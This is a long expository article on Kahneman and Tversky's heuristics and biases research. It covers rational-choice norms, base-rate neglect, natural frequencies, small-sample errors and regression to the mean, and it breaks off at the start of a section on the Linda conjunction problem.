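# Heuristics and biases research and the claim that people depart systematically from full rationality

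## Full rationality and what counts as a systematic departure from it

Heuristics and biases research studies how people judge probabilities and choose between uncertain options, and above all the errors they make. Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) and Amos Tversky (1937–1996), two Israeli psychologists, began it at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem around 1969. They held that people rely on a few mental shortcuts, called heuristics, which produce errors in predictable directions, called biases. The work spread into economics, where the standard theory describes people who make no such errors, and from there into law and government. Kahneman received half of the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for having "integrated insights from psychological research into economic science", according to the Nobel Prize's *Daniel Kahneman* page.

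Whether people depart from full rationality depends on what the term means. In this debate it nearly always means economics' standard model of rational choice, in which a person has consistent beliefs and stable preferences and picks the best available option.

### The rational-choice model

DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics*, describes the economic model of a fully rational person, who maximises a utility function (a numerical score for how much they want each outcome), processes the available information correctly, and has preferences that stay consistent over time and do not depend on how the options are worded. Half a century earlier, Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described the same figure as "economic man", who knows his surroundings well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action best satisfies them. Both descriptions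 combine several requirements, and a person can meet one and fail another, so it helps to consider each separately.

Start with beliefs. A rational person's degrees of belief behave like probabilities: they lie between 0 and 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of the two. When evidence arrives, the person revises the beliefs by Bayes's rule:

$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

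Here *H* is a hypothesis, *D* is the new data, *P(H)* is the belief in *H* before the data (the prior), and *P(H|D)* is the belief afterwards (the posterior). Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and a woman has no idea which colour is in the majority, so her prior that the urn is mostly red is 1/2. She draws a red ball. A mostly red urn gives a red ball with probability 2/3 and a mostly white one with probability 1/3, so *P(D)* is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. Her posterior is (2/3 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3.

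Her odds have moved from 1:1 to 2:1. If she puts the ball back each time and keeps drawing, each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them. After twelve reds and eight whites in total, there are four more reds than whites, so the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16:1.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the usual definition of rational choice in 1981. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a rational person takes the gamble with the highest expected utility. For a man whose utility for money is its square root, a coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 1/2 × 10 = 5, and a sure $45 has a utility of about 6.7. It is therefore rational for him to be cautious and take the $45, even though the toss pays $50 on average.

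*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks four of the simpler principles that expected utility rests on by how hard they are to reject.

- **Independence** (they call it cancellation) is the easiest to doubt. If someone prefers prize A to prize B, they should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow" to "B if it rains tomorrow", because the two tickets pay the same, nothing, on a dry day.
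- **Transitivity** means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap round the circle and end up with the original item and less money.
- **Dominance** means choosing an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others.
- **Invariance** means that a choice does not depend on how the same options are described. A treatment that 90 patients in 100 survive is also a treatment that kills 10 in 100, and a rational patient responds to both descriptions alike.

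Many theorists gave up independence after the French economist Maurice Allais built a pair of gambles in 1953 that lead people to violate it, and they wrote looser theories of rational choice that permit the violation. Hardly anyone is willing to give up invariance. A patient whose decision changes with the wording seems to have made a mistake on any theory.

In this model, a rational person also discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay shrinks the value of a reward by the same proportion. A woman who values next year's money at 90 per cent of today's values money two years off at 81 per cent. She would rather have $120 in two years (worth $97.20 to her now) than $100 in one year (worth $90). When the year has passed, she compares $120 in a year (worth $108) with $100 immediately, and still prefers to wait. A rational person may discount the future steeply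 or only slightly, but does not reverse a plan merely because the date has come closer.

Finally, preferences have to be stable. Otherwise the other requirements would rule out much less, since anyone whose choices formed a circle could reply that their tastes had changed between one question and the next. DellaVigna's summary also assumes that people care only about their own payoffs. Consistency does not require this extra assumption about motives, because someone who gives half their income to strangers can satisfy all the other requirements.

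### Describing people and advising them

People use models of judgment and choice to make three kinds of claim. A normative claim sets a standard for how an ideal reasoner would judge or choose. A descriptive claim reports what people do. A prescriptive claim advises real people, given their limits, on how to do better, and good advice may differ greatly from the ideal. Few people can apply Bayes's rule in their heads, so the best advice may be to write the numbers down or to ask someone with a computer for help.

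Expected utility began as a normative theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave it its modern form in the 1940s, were asking how someone *should* decide, so they collected no data, as the economists Richard Thaler and Alex Imas note in Chicago Booth Review's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*. Economists then used the theory to predict what people would do. Tversky and Kahneman list decent reasons for doing so. People are fairly good at getting what they want, especially when they have incentives and chances to learn. Competition weeds out firms and individuals who choose badly. And the theory's principles are so appealing that one would expect most people to follow them.

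In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people violated even dominance and invariance when the violation was hard to spot, but obeyed them when it was obvious. Tversky and Kahneman regarded both principles as beyond dispute for an ideal reasoner and false of actual people, so they concluded that no single theory could be both right as a standard and accurate as a description. The argument needs both premises, so anyone who doubts that the standard binds people can accept all the data and still resist the conclusion.

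### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Economists had long accepted that people make mistakes, but they assumed that one person's overestimate would offset another's underestimate, according to Econlib's entry on Kahneman. Evidence of mistakes alone would therefore not trouble them.

Suppose a thousand homeowners guess the cost of a roof repair that will cost $10,000. If half say $12,000 and half say $8,000, everyone is wrong by $2,000, but the average guess is exactly right. This is noise, error with no consistent direction. If instead eight hundred say $8,000 and two hundred say $12,000, everyone is still wrong by $2,000, but the average guess is $8,800. With a million homeowners, the average would still be $1,200 too low if the proportions stayed the same. This is bias, error that runs in a predictable direction and so does not average out.

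Noise is not harmless, though. Suppose a contractor offers the first group a fixed price of $11,000. Nobody who knew the true cost would sign, but the five hundred who expect to pay $12,000 will, and each overpays by $1,000. Their neighbours' guesses on the low side do nothing to help them. So "the errors cancel" is true of the average belief and often false of what people go on to do. Still, noise gives an economist no way to say which way a crowd will be wrong, and bias does. (Some economists add that trading in a market strips out biased errors too, which is a separate argument.)

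To call a judgment biased, a researcher also needs a norm for deciding whether it is right or wrong. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2003) distinguishes two ways to get such a norm. In some experiments, people estimate a quantity that can be looked up, so errors are plain. In others, the researcher compares a pattern of answers with the principles of probability or statistics, and the claim of error is more open to argument.

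In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the article that made the programme famous, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) recognised part of the difficulty. They wrote that rational judgments must be compatible with all of a person's beliefs, as well as consistent with one another. For example, a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely after every run of heads can have perfectly consistent probabilities, but they conflict with his belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that there is no simple formal procedure for checking this compatibility.

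### Simon's limits and Edwards's cautious Bayesians

Simon doubted the classical model of economic man before Kahneman and Tversky did, and his 1955 paper tried to replace it. The model requires a person to foresee every possible outcome, value and rank them all, and assign a probability to everything uncertain. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when facing choices of any complexity. His own evidence was thin, since he relied on introspection and what he called casual empiricism, but it seems fair to place the burden of proof on the model's defenders.

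Simon instead described a person who looks for an option that is good enough. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he hears the next, so he can't compare them all and pick the best. He takes the first offer of at least that much. Simon later called this satisficing. By his rough estimate, sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but a player who searches only for a clearly winning line needs to examine fewer than a hundred. He called decision making with limited information, time and computing power bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

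Limits like these do not tell anyone which way a person will err. A rushed and ignorant chooser might simply be noisy.

The first large body of evidence that people's errors run in a consistent direction came from Ward Edwards, an American psychologist who in the 1960s compared people's probability judgments with the results of Bayes's rule. In a typical experiment, the participant sees two bags of poker chips, one with 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, and the participant estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

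People moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. In three experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities, did not fade as the data accumulated, and shrank when each chip carried less information. Participants learned more when they were paid for accuracy. Reviewing the research two years later in *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have changed them. In the urn example, where twelve reds and eight whites justify odds of 16 to 1 (a probability of 94 per cent), someone who gives each ball half its proper weight arrives at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and someone who gives each ball a fifth of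 its proper weight arrives at only about 64 per cent. Edwards thought people understood each single draw well enough and mainly had trouble combining the evidence.

Conservatism counts as a bias, but a mild one that a defender of the rational-choice model could accept, because participants' changes of opinion were orderly and roughly proportional to the correct ones. It may not even be an error. A participant who suspects that the experimenter may not be drawing chips at random has good reason to give the draws less weight, because under Bayes's rule evidence from an unreliable source should change opinion less.

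### Kahneman and Tversky's questions

Tversky came to Kahneman's seminar with news of this sort. Lewis (2016), in *How Two Trailblazing Psychologists Turned the World of Decision Science Upside Down*, dates the visit to the spring of 1969, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio* dates it to 1968. Kahneman recalled in a public talk, covered in Harvard Magazine's *Rediscovering the Unconscious* (2014), that Tversky told him about research suggesting people had a good intuitive grasp of statistics. That did not match Kahneman's experience of himself and others, and the two began to argue about it.

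Kahneman and Tversky's first test was a questionnaire. Kahneman wrote most of the questions, and that summer Tversky gave them to professionals at the American Psychological Association's annual meeting and at a conference of mathematical psychologists. Two of the respondents had written statistics textbooks. One question was roughly this: the average IQ of a city's eighth-graders is 100, and a researcher draws a random sample of 50. The first child tested scores 150. What average should the researcher expect for the whole sample? The answer is 101, since the other 49 children should still average 100, and (150 + 49 × 100) ÷ 50 = 101. Anyone who says 100 is assuming that the other children will score below average to offset the first, but their scores don't depend on the first child's.

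The resulting paper, published in 1971, reported that these experts' intuitions took hardly any account of sample size. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman recalled being struck that people who knew the statistics well still relied on the faulty intuition, even for real decisions such as how many subjects to recruit for an experiment.

This set the pattern for later work. Kahneman told Princeton Alumni Weekly (*Kahneman sums up a lifetime spent probing how we think*) that he and Tversky looked for problems where they knew the correct answer and could compare it with their own intuition. This is an efficient way to find errors. But the problems were chosen because they trip people up, so the share of wrong answers in these experiments doesn't show how often people make mistakes in everyday life.

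Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article uses a comparison with eyesight to explain why researchers look for errors in judgment. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule is sensible because, in any given scene, more distant objects look blurrier. But people overestimate distances in fog, when everything looks blurry, and underestimate them on very clear days. When the rule works, its results look just like accurate perception, so an observer cannot tell that anyone is using it. The errors show that people are using the rule, and they are biases because an observer who knows the rule could predict their direction.

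Tversky and Kahneman thought judgments of probability worked the same way. They wrote that heuristics are "quite useful, but sometimes they lead to severe and systematic errors", though popular accounts tend to mention only the errors.

### Answering an easier question

A heuristic is a simple procedure that answers a hard question approximately and with little effort. The 1974 article used the word for three procedures that did not clearly resemble one another. In 2002, Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a common mechanism, attribute substitution, in which someone trying to judge one thing (the target attribute) instead judges another that comes more readily to mind (the heuristic attribute), usually without noticing.

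Kahneman illustrates how people can answer one question in place of another with a 1988 survey by Fritz Strack and colleagues. Students were asked how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. On Kahneman's reading, the dating question evoked a feeling about the student's love life, which the student then reported as an answer about life in general. He admits that this is an inference, because the correlations alone do not show what the students were thinking.

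Substitution explains why errors would be biased rather than noisy. If many people replace the same hard question with the same easy one, they will err in the same direction wherever the two questions have different answers.

It does not explain why people fail to catch the mistake. To explain that, Kahneman borrowed a distinction from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. They used "System 1" for mental operations that are fast, automatic and effortless, such as sensing hostility in a voice, and "System 2" for slow, deliberate and effortful ones, such as multiplying 17 by 258. The labels refer to types of process, and Kahneman warned that a phrase like "System 2 monitors System 1" was shorthand for a prediction that people will express more of their first impressions unchecked when they are busy with another demanding task, such as holding a string of digits in memory.

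Frederick's best-known puzzle shows how little people can check their first answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but nearly everyone thinks first of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got it wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. They could all have done the arithmetic, but it seems they felt no need to.

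Intuition can also be right. A chess master who glances at a board and announces mate in three is relying on it, and so is a nurse who senses that a patient's heart is about to fail. For both of them, long practice has made the right answer the first one that comes to mind.

### The claim at issue

The claim that people depart systematically from full rationality has three parts, and someone could accept the first while denying the other two.

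1. Errors exist. People's judgments and choices break the norms of the rational-choice model. A critic can reply that the norm does not apply to the problem, or that participants understood the question differently from the experimenter.
2. The errors are systematic. They run in directions that a researcher can predict from the heuristic, so a larger crowd does not wash them out. A critic can grant that people blunder constantly and hold that the blunders are mostly noise.
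3. The errors matter to economic behaviour. They show up when people shop, save and invest with their own money, and they are large enough to affect prices or people's welfare. A critic can accept every laboratory result and hold that experience and competition take care of the rest.

"Irrational" appears in none of the three, and getting to it takes a further argument about why the norms should bind anyone.

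The experiments of the 1970s mostly addressed the first two parts. Support for the third came largely from economists, especially Thaler. When he won the 2017 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) credited him with evidence suggesting that individual psychology does not disappear when many people interact in markets. Thaler and Imas go further in Chicago Booth Review. They report that most of the classic anomalies held up when they reran the experiments, and that they know of no published laboratory finding that collapsed merely because someone raised the stakes or moved the study out of the laboratory. They add that the size of the effects varies considerably between settings. That variation is a serious problem for an economist trying to predict behavior in a particular market, even if every one of the original effects is real.

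## Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance

The first heuristic in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article was representativeness. Someone who uses it judges how likely a thing is to belong to a class, or to have come from a process, by how closely it resembles that class or process. The article gave the example of Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail. Given descriptions like this, participants ranked occupations such as farmer, salesman and librarian in the same order by likelihood as by similarity.

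Resemblance is a reasonable clue, since a shy, tidy man probably is more likely to be a librarian than a loud, messy one. But some facts change a probability without changing a resemblance. Suppose the description fits ten times as large a share of librarians as of farmers, and there are twenty farmers for every librarian. Steve is then twice as likely to be a farmer as a librarian, yet the number of farmers doesn't affect how much he resembles one. Sample size, the neighbour's reliability and the role of luck in a result can also change a probability without changing a resemblance, and a person who judges purely by resemblance will overlook all of these facts.

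### Engineers and lawyers

A base rate is how common something is in the population, before any evidence about the case at hand. To test whether people use base rates, Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 171 participants the same five short personality descriptions and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the descriptions came at random from a file on 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the file covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. One description was of Jack, a careful family man with no interest in politics who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

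Kahneman and Tversky did not need to know how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering. The odds form of Bayes's rule keeps the base rate apart from the description:

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(L\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid L)}$$

Here *E* is "engineer", *L* is "lawyer" and *D* is the description. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers, and it is the same for both groups. Their odds should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, whatever the description. If Jack's description is four times as common among engineers as among lawyers, the first group should give a 90 per cent probability that he is an engineer, and the second group 63 per cent.

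Across the descriptions, the first group's average answer was 55 per cent and the second's was 50. The difference was statistically significant, but the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. But when Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man from the file without describing him, the two groups correctly answered 70 and 30 per cent.

Another description was of Dick, a 30-year-old married man who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, so the answers should again have been 70 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other. The median answer was 50 per cent in both. The useless description seems to have led people to ignore the proportions they had been given.

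The result for Dick has varied widely across replications. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a persistent critic of the heuristics and biases programme, collected them in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991). The gap between the two groups' average answers ranged from zero to 37 percentage points, where full use of the base rate would produce a gap of 40. Most studies fell between zero and 37, so a useless description usually reduces people's use of the base rate without eliminating it.

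### The cab problem

The most famous base-rate problem is about a cab rather than a personality sketch. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman 1981) discusses a version in which a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. The city's cabs are 85 per cent Green and 15 per cent Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that he gets each colour right 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

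$$P(\text{Blue}\mid\text{witness says Blue})=\frac{0.8\times0.15}{0.8\times0.15+0.2\times0.85}=\frac{0.12}{0.29}\approx0.41$$

Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 29 Blue. Of these, 12 are Blue cabs that he identifies correctly and 17 are Green cabs that he gets wrong. The cab is still more likely to be Green, even though he is a fairly good witness, because there are so many Green cabs that his mistakes about them outnumber his correct identifications of Blue ones.

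The most common answer, and the median, is 80 per cent, which is the witness's reliability. When the problem leaves out the witness, almost everyone gives the base rate of 15 per cent.

A small change to the story makes people take the base rate into account. Tversky and Kahneman told other participants that the two companies were equal in size but that Green cabs were involved in 85 per cent of the city's cab accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the median answer dropped to 60 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause. The accident figures suggest that Green drivers are reckless, which makes any particular Green cab a likelier culprit, whereas the number of Green cabs on the road gives no reason to suspect any one of them. The psychologist Icek Ajzen had found something similar with exam results. Participants put a student's chance of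 passing 34 points higher when they learned that 75 per cent of the class had passed than when 75 per cent had failed. The gap shrank to 12 points when the 75 per cent described a group that a researcher had deliberately picked to interview mostly passes or mostly failures.

The cab problem is good evidence that people underuse base rates, but it does little to show that they do so because they judge by resemblance, since a witness's word does not resemble a Blue cab the way Jack resembles an engineer. Tversky and Kahneman accepted this, noting that people also neglect base rates in judgments that representativeness cannot readily explain.

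### Underweighted or ignored?

Gigerenzer suspected that participants in the engineer study had not believed that the descriptions were drawn at random. People who guess guests' professions on television quizzes, for example, know that the producers chose the guests for being unusual. So he and two colleagues had participants draw the descriptions blindly from an urn themselves. The participants' judgments were closer to Bayes's rule than to complete neglect of base rates, and Gigerenzer said that the neglect had disappeared.

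Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, thought this premature. In Gigerenzer's own data, the answers for all six informative descriptions still missed the correct value by 6.6 to 15.5 points, always in the direction that representativeness predicts. Other researchers had let participants draw numbered balls from a bingo cage and found that they still gave base rates too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that people use base rates more when the base rates come after the description, when they change from one question to the next, and when the experimenter encourages people to think like statisticians.

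Their summary was that people generally underweight the base rates they are given but do not ignore them. This seems right, and it is a weaker claim than many readers took from the 1974 article, in which Tversky and Kahneman wrote that participants "effectively ignored" base rates once they had a description. (Tversky and Kahneman later explained that they used "neglect" to cover gross underweighting as well.) The amount of underweighting depends heavily on the problem.

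Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, plan to rerun seven studies from the 1973 paper, including the one about engineers and lawyers. The results in their draft are computer-generated placeholders, so it offers no evidence yet.

### Counting people

Doctors make the same kind of mistake. In 1978, researchers asked 60 students and physicians at Harvard Medical School this question. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Almost half said 95 per cent, and the average answer was 56 per cent. If the test catches every real case, the correct answer is about 2 per cent, which only 11 of the 60 gave.

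With probabilities, the calculation takes several steps. The healthy share of the population is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. Multiplying it by the false positive rate of 0.05 gives 0.04995, the probability of being healthy and testing positive. Adding the 0.001 who are ill and test positive gives 0.05095, the total probability of testing positive. The probability that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 0.001 ÷ 0.05095, or about 0.02.

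In a group of 1,000 people, one would have the disease and test positive, and about 50 healthy people would also test positive. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore about 1 in 51. This calculation takes only one addition and one division. The base rate doesn't have to be multiplied in because the counts already reflect it, since there are 50 false positives only because so many people are healthy. Such counts are called natural frequencies. Rescaling each group to 100, as in "100 of every 100 sick people and 5 of every 100 healthy people test positive", removes the advantage because the figures no longer show that the sick are rare.

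Leda Cosmides and John Tooby tried the question on Stanford undergraduates. Only 12 per cent answered the original wording correctly, compared with 76 per cent when the question used counts. In another group, 23 of 25 students got it right after marking who was sick and who tested positive on a page of 100 squares, each representing one person. The version with counts also included two details missing from the original, that the test never misses a case and that the sample was random. Cosmides and Tooby tested further wordings and found that these details explained less than half of the gain.

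Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported a similar effect in 1995. When they presented base rates, hit rates and false-alarm rates as counts, the share of answers that followed Bayes's rule roughly tripled, to about half. Researchers agreed that the format helped but disagreed about why. In 1991, Gigerenzer had proposed that the untrained mind thinks in frequencies and treats the probability of a single event as a different kind of question. That can't be the whole explanation, because percentages of a population are frequencies too, and they didn't help. By 1996, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer attributed the gain to counts requiring fewer mental steps.

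According to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky held that counts make the correct answer transparent. He compared this to Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing power. His complaint is fair, since the explanation that counts require fewer steps at least predicts that percentages won't help. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the wording that reduces the arithmetic also lets a reader see one sick person among 51 positives.

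Kahneman and Tversky also doubted that experience with real cases would teach people the right answer. They cited a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which participants diagnosed 250 patients and learned after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When participants later estimated how often each symptom went with the rarer disease, they answered as though the two diseases were equally common.

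The dispute over why counts help hardly matters to a doctor explaining a test result. People give more correct answers with counts than with percentages, though even with counts, about half the answers to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's problems were wrong.

### Small samples and runs of luck

A larger sample is more reliable, but its size does not affect how closely it resembles the population it came from. Tversky and Kahneman told undergraduates about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked which hospital recorded more days over a year on which more than 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 21 said the larger hospital, 21 said the smaller, and 53 said about the same.

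The answer is the smaller hospital. If boys and girls are equally likely, it should have about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25. Small samples stray from the average more often than large ones, which is why four coin tosses will quite often come up all heads or all tails and forty practically never will.

People make the same mistake with the urn from the last section. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws twelve red and eight white. The second person has better evidence that the urn is mostly red, but most people think the first does, because 80 per cent of the first sample is red against 60 per cent of the second. The odds depend only on how many more reds than whites were drawn. The first person's three extra reds give odds of 8 to 1, and the second person's four give 16 to 1.

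People also expect short sequences to look random. They consider the coin tosses H-T-H-T-T-H more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T or H-H-H-H-T-H, although each has a probability of 1 in 64. The same expectation leads to the gambler's fallacy. After a long run of red at roulette, people think black is due because it would make the sequence look more typical of the wheel. But later outcomes don't compensate for earlier ones. If a fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row, the expected result of the next 990 tosses is 495 heads and 495 tails, so the expected surplus of heads is still ten after 1,000 tosses. The expected percentage of heads falls to 50.5 only because the surplus is now a small fraction of the total.

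At least some of the gambler's error lies in his reasoning, so he is not merely reasoning soundly from an odd theory about coins. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin tested this in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* by asking each participant many questions about the same tosses and paying for accuracy. No coherent theory of the coin could account for participants' beliefs about both particular sequences and totals.

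These findings have replicated well. Kahneman and Tversky first published the hospital, urn and coin problems in 1972. Researchers later reran nine problems from that paper with 623 online participants in a preregistered study, committing to their predictions and analysis beforehand, and got the original result on eight.

The evidence from their 1971 questionnaire on experts' intuitions about samples is weaker. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, called the original article "shockingly sparse on details" and knew of no replication. He was approving a plan by Hong and Feldman to ask laypeople reworded versions of the questions and to vary the sample sizes. They had not yet collected any data, so the approval is not evidence for or against the original finding.

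Practice may help a little. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker trained 100 people with science or social science backgrounds to judge whether two sets of points came from the same population. Participants improved, but only 38 per cent reported learning to wait for larger samples before answering.

### Weak evidence and regression to the mean

Resemblance also leads people to make extreme predictions from flimsy evidence. In one study, students read accounts of single practice lessons by trainee teachers. Some rated the quality of the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings. But one lesson is a poor guide to a career, so the predictions should have been much closer to average.

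When scores are measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average, the best prediction of a second score is the first score multiplied by *r*, the correlation between the two measures. Kahneman and Tversky studied experienced officers who assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and predicted their final grades. The officers knew that their predictions correlated with the results at only about 0.2 to 0.4. A candidate who impressed them by two standard deviations should have received a predicted grade only 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations above average. Instead, the predicted grades were as spread out as the real ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

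People do discount evidence when it seems to be the wrong kind. Kahneman and Tversky gave three groups the same ten percentile scores and asked them to predict students' grade averages. They told one group that the scores were class ranks in those same grades, another that they came from a test of mental concentration that varied with sleep and mood, and the third that they came from a test of humour. The predictions from concentration were about as spread out as those from grades (standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.91), while the predictions from humour were less spread out (0.69). Concentration seems similar to academic ability and humour doesn't, and that apparently influenced participants more than the warning that the concentration test was unreliable.

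When a result depends partly on luck, an extreme one is usually followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean. Experienced flight instructors had noticed that trainees praised for an exceptionally smooth landing usually did worse on the next one, while trainees shouted at after a rough landing usually improved. They concluded that praise harms and criticism helps. But an exceptionally smooth landing usually takes luck as well as skill, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. The trainees would have got worse after their best landings and better after their worst ones even if the instructors had said nothing. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that because people tend to praise good performances and punish bad ones, chance alone will make punishment look effective and praise look useless.

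### Is representativeness an explanation?

In 1996, Gigerenzer complained that nobody had defined representativeness after 25 years. In his view, such heuristics explain too little, because nobody knows when people will use them, and too much, because a researcher can fit one of them to almost any result afterwards. If people give base rates too little weight, the researcher can credit representativeness. If they give them too much weight, as Edwards's participants did, the researcher can credit anchoring instead and say that people started from the base rate and adjusted too little.

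Kahneman and Tversky replied that there is no need to define resemblance in advance if participants can rate it. They had collected such ratings in 1973, using a description of Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who likes neat systems and corny puns and has little sympathy for other people. One group estimated what share of American graduate students was in each of nine fields. Another ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying each.

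| Field | Estimated share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
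| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the base rates. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, a field that people estimated to be about three times as large. The students did so even though they distrusted the personality tests behind the description.

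The students were also slow to doubt the description of Tom. In Kahneman and Tversky's earlier version of *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), they then learned that he was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and had to explain his choice. Only 24 per cent mentioned that the description might be wrong.

Gigerenzer objected that the students were not told that Tom had been picked at random. But Kahneman and Tversky had repeated the experiment with five other descriptions, telling participants that these were selected at random. The correlations between judged likelihood and judged similarity ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Some participants were told that predictions like theirs were right 55 per cent of the time, and others 27 per cent. The second group was less confident, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates.

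This reply is good as far as it goes, because one group's similarity rankings predicted another group's likelihood rankings, and that prediction could easily have failed. The correlations compare group averages, though, so they are weaker evidence of how any one student reached an answer. Gigerenzer's objection is much stronger for the hospital problem, where Tversky and Kahneman did not report separate ratings of resemblance. They wrote that students "presumably" found the two hospitals' results equally representative, and the only evidence for that is the answers it is supposed to explain.

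Knowing how people rate resemblance also does not tell us when they will rely on it. Edwards's participants gave the evidence too little weight, while Kahneman and Tversky's gave it too much. No one could have predicted from the idea of representativeness alone which mistake people would make.

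## The conjunction fallacy: the Linda problem as a test case

Disputes about base rates often come down to whether participants trusted the experimenter's figures or could manage the arithmetic. The conjunction rule needs neither figures nor arithmetic. Two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either of them is alone:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(B)$$

Drawing a red queen from a pack of cards can't be more likely than drawing a queen, because every red queen is a queen. The conjunction rule therefore follows almost directly from logic. It holds whether or not the two conditions are related, and it holds in several theories of belief that reject the standard laws of probability. A researcher can also spot a violation without knowing the true probabilities.

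To test the rule, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, invented a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable. The statements included that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both.

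Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". So did 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman also ran a between-subjects test, in which some people saw a list with the combined statement and others saw a list with the two separate ones. Undergraduates gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is most probable. The averages were the same when each person ranked both statements, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both to notice the overlap and correct themselves.

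Tversky and Kahneman then made the overlap harder to miss by removing every option except "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" and asking 142 undergraduates which was more probable. Even so, 85 per cent committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing "feminist bank teller".

### How far resemblance explains it

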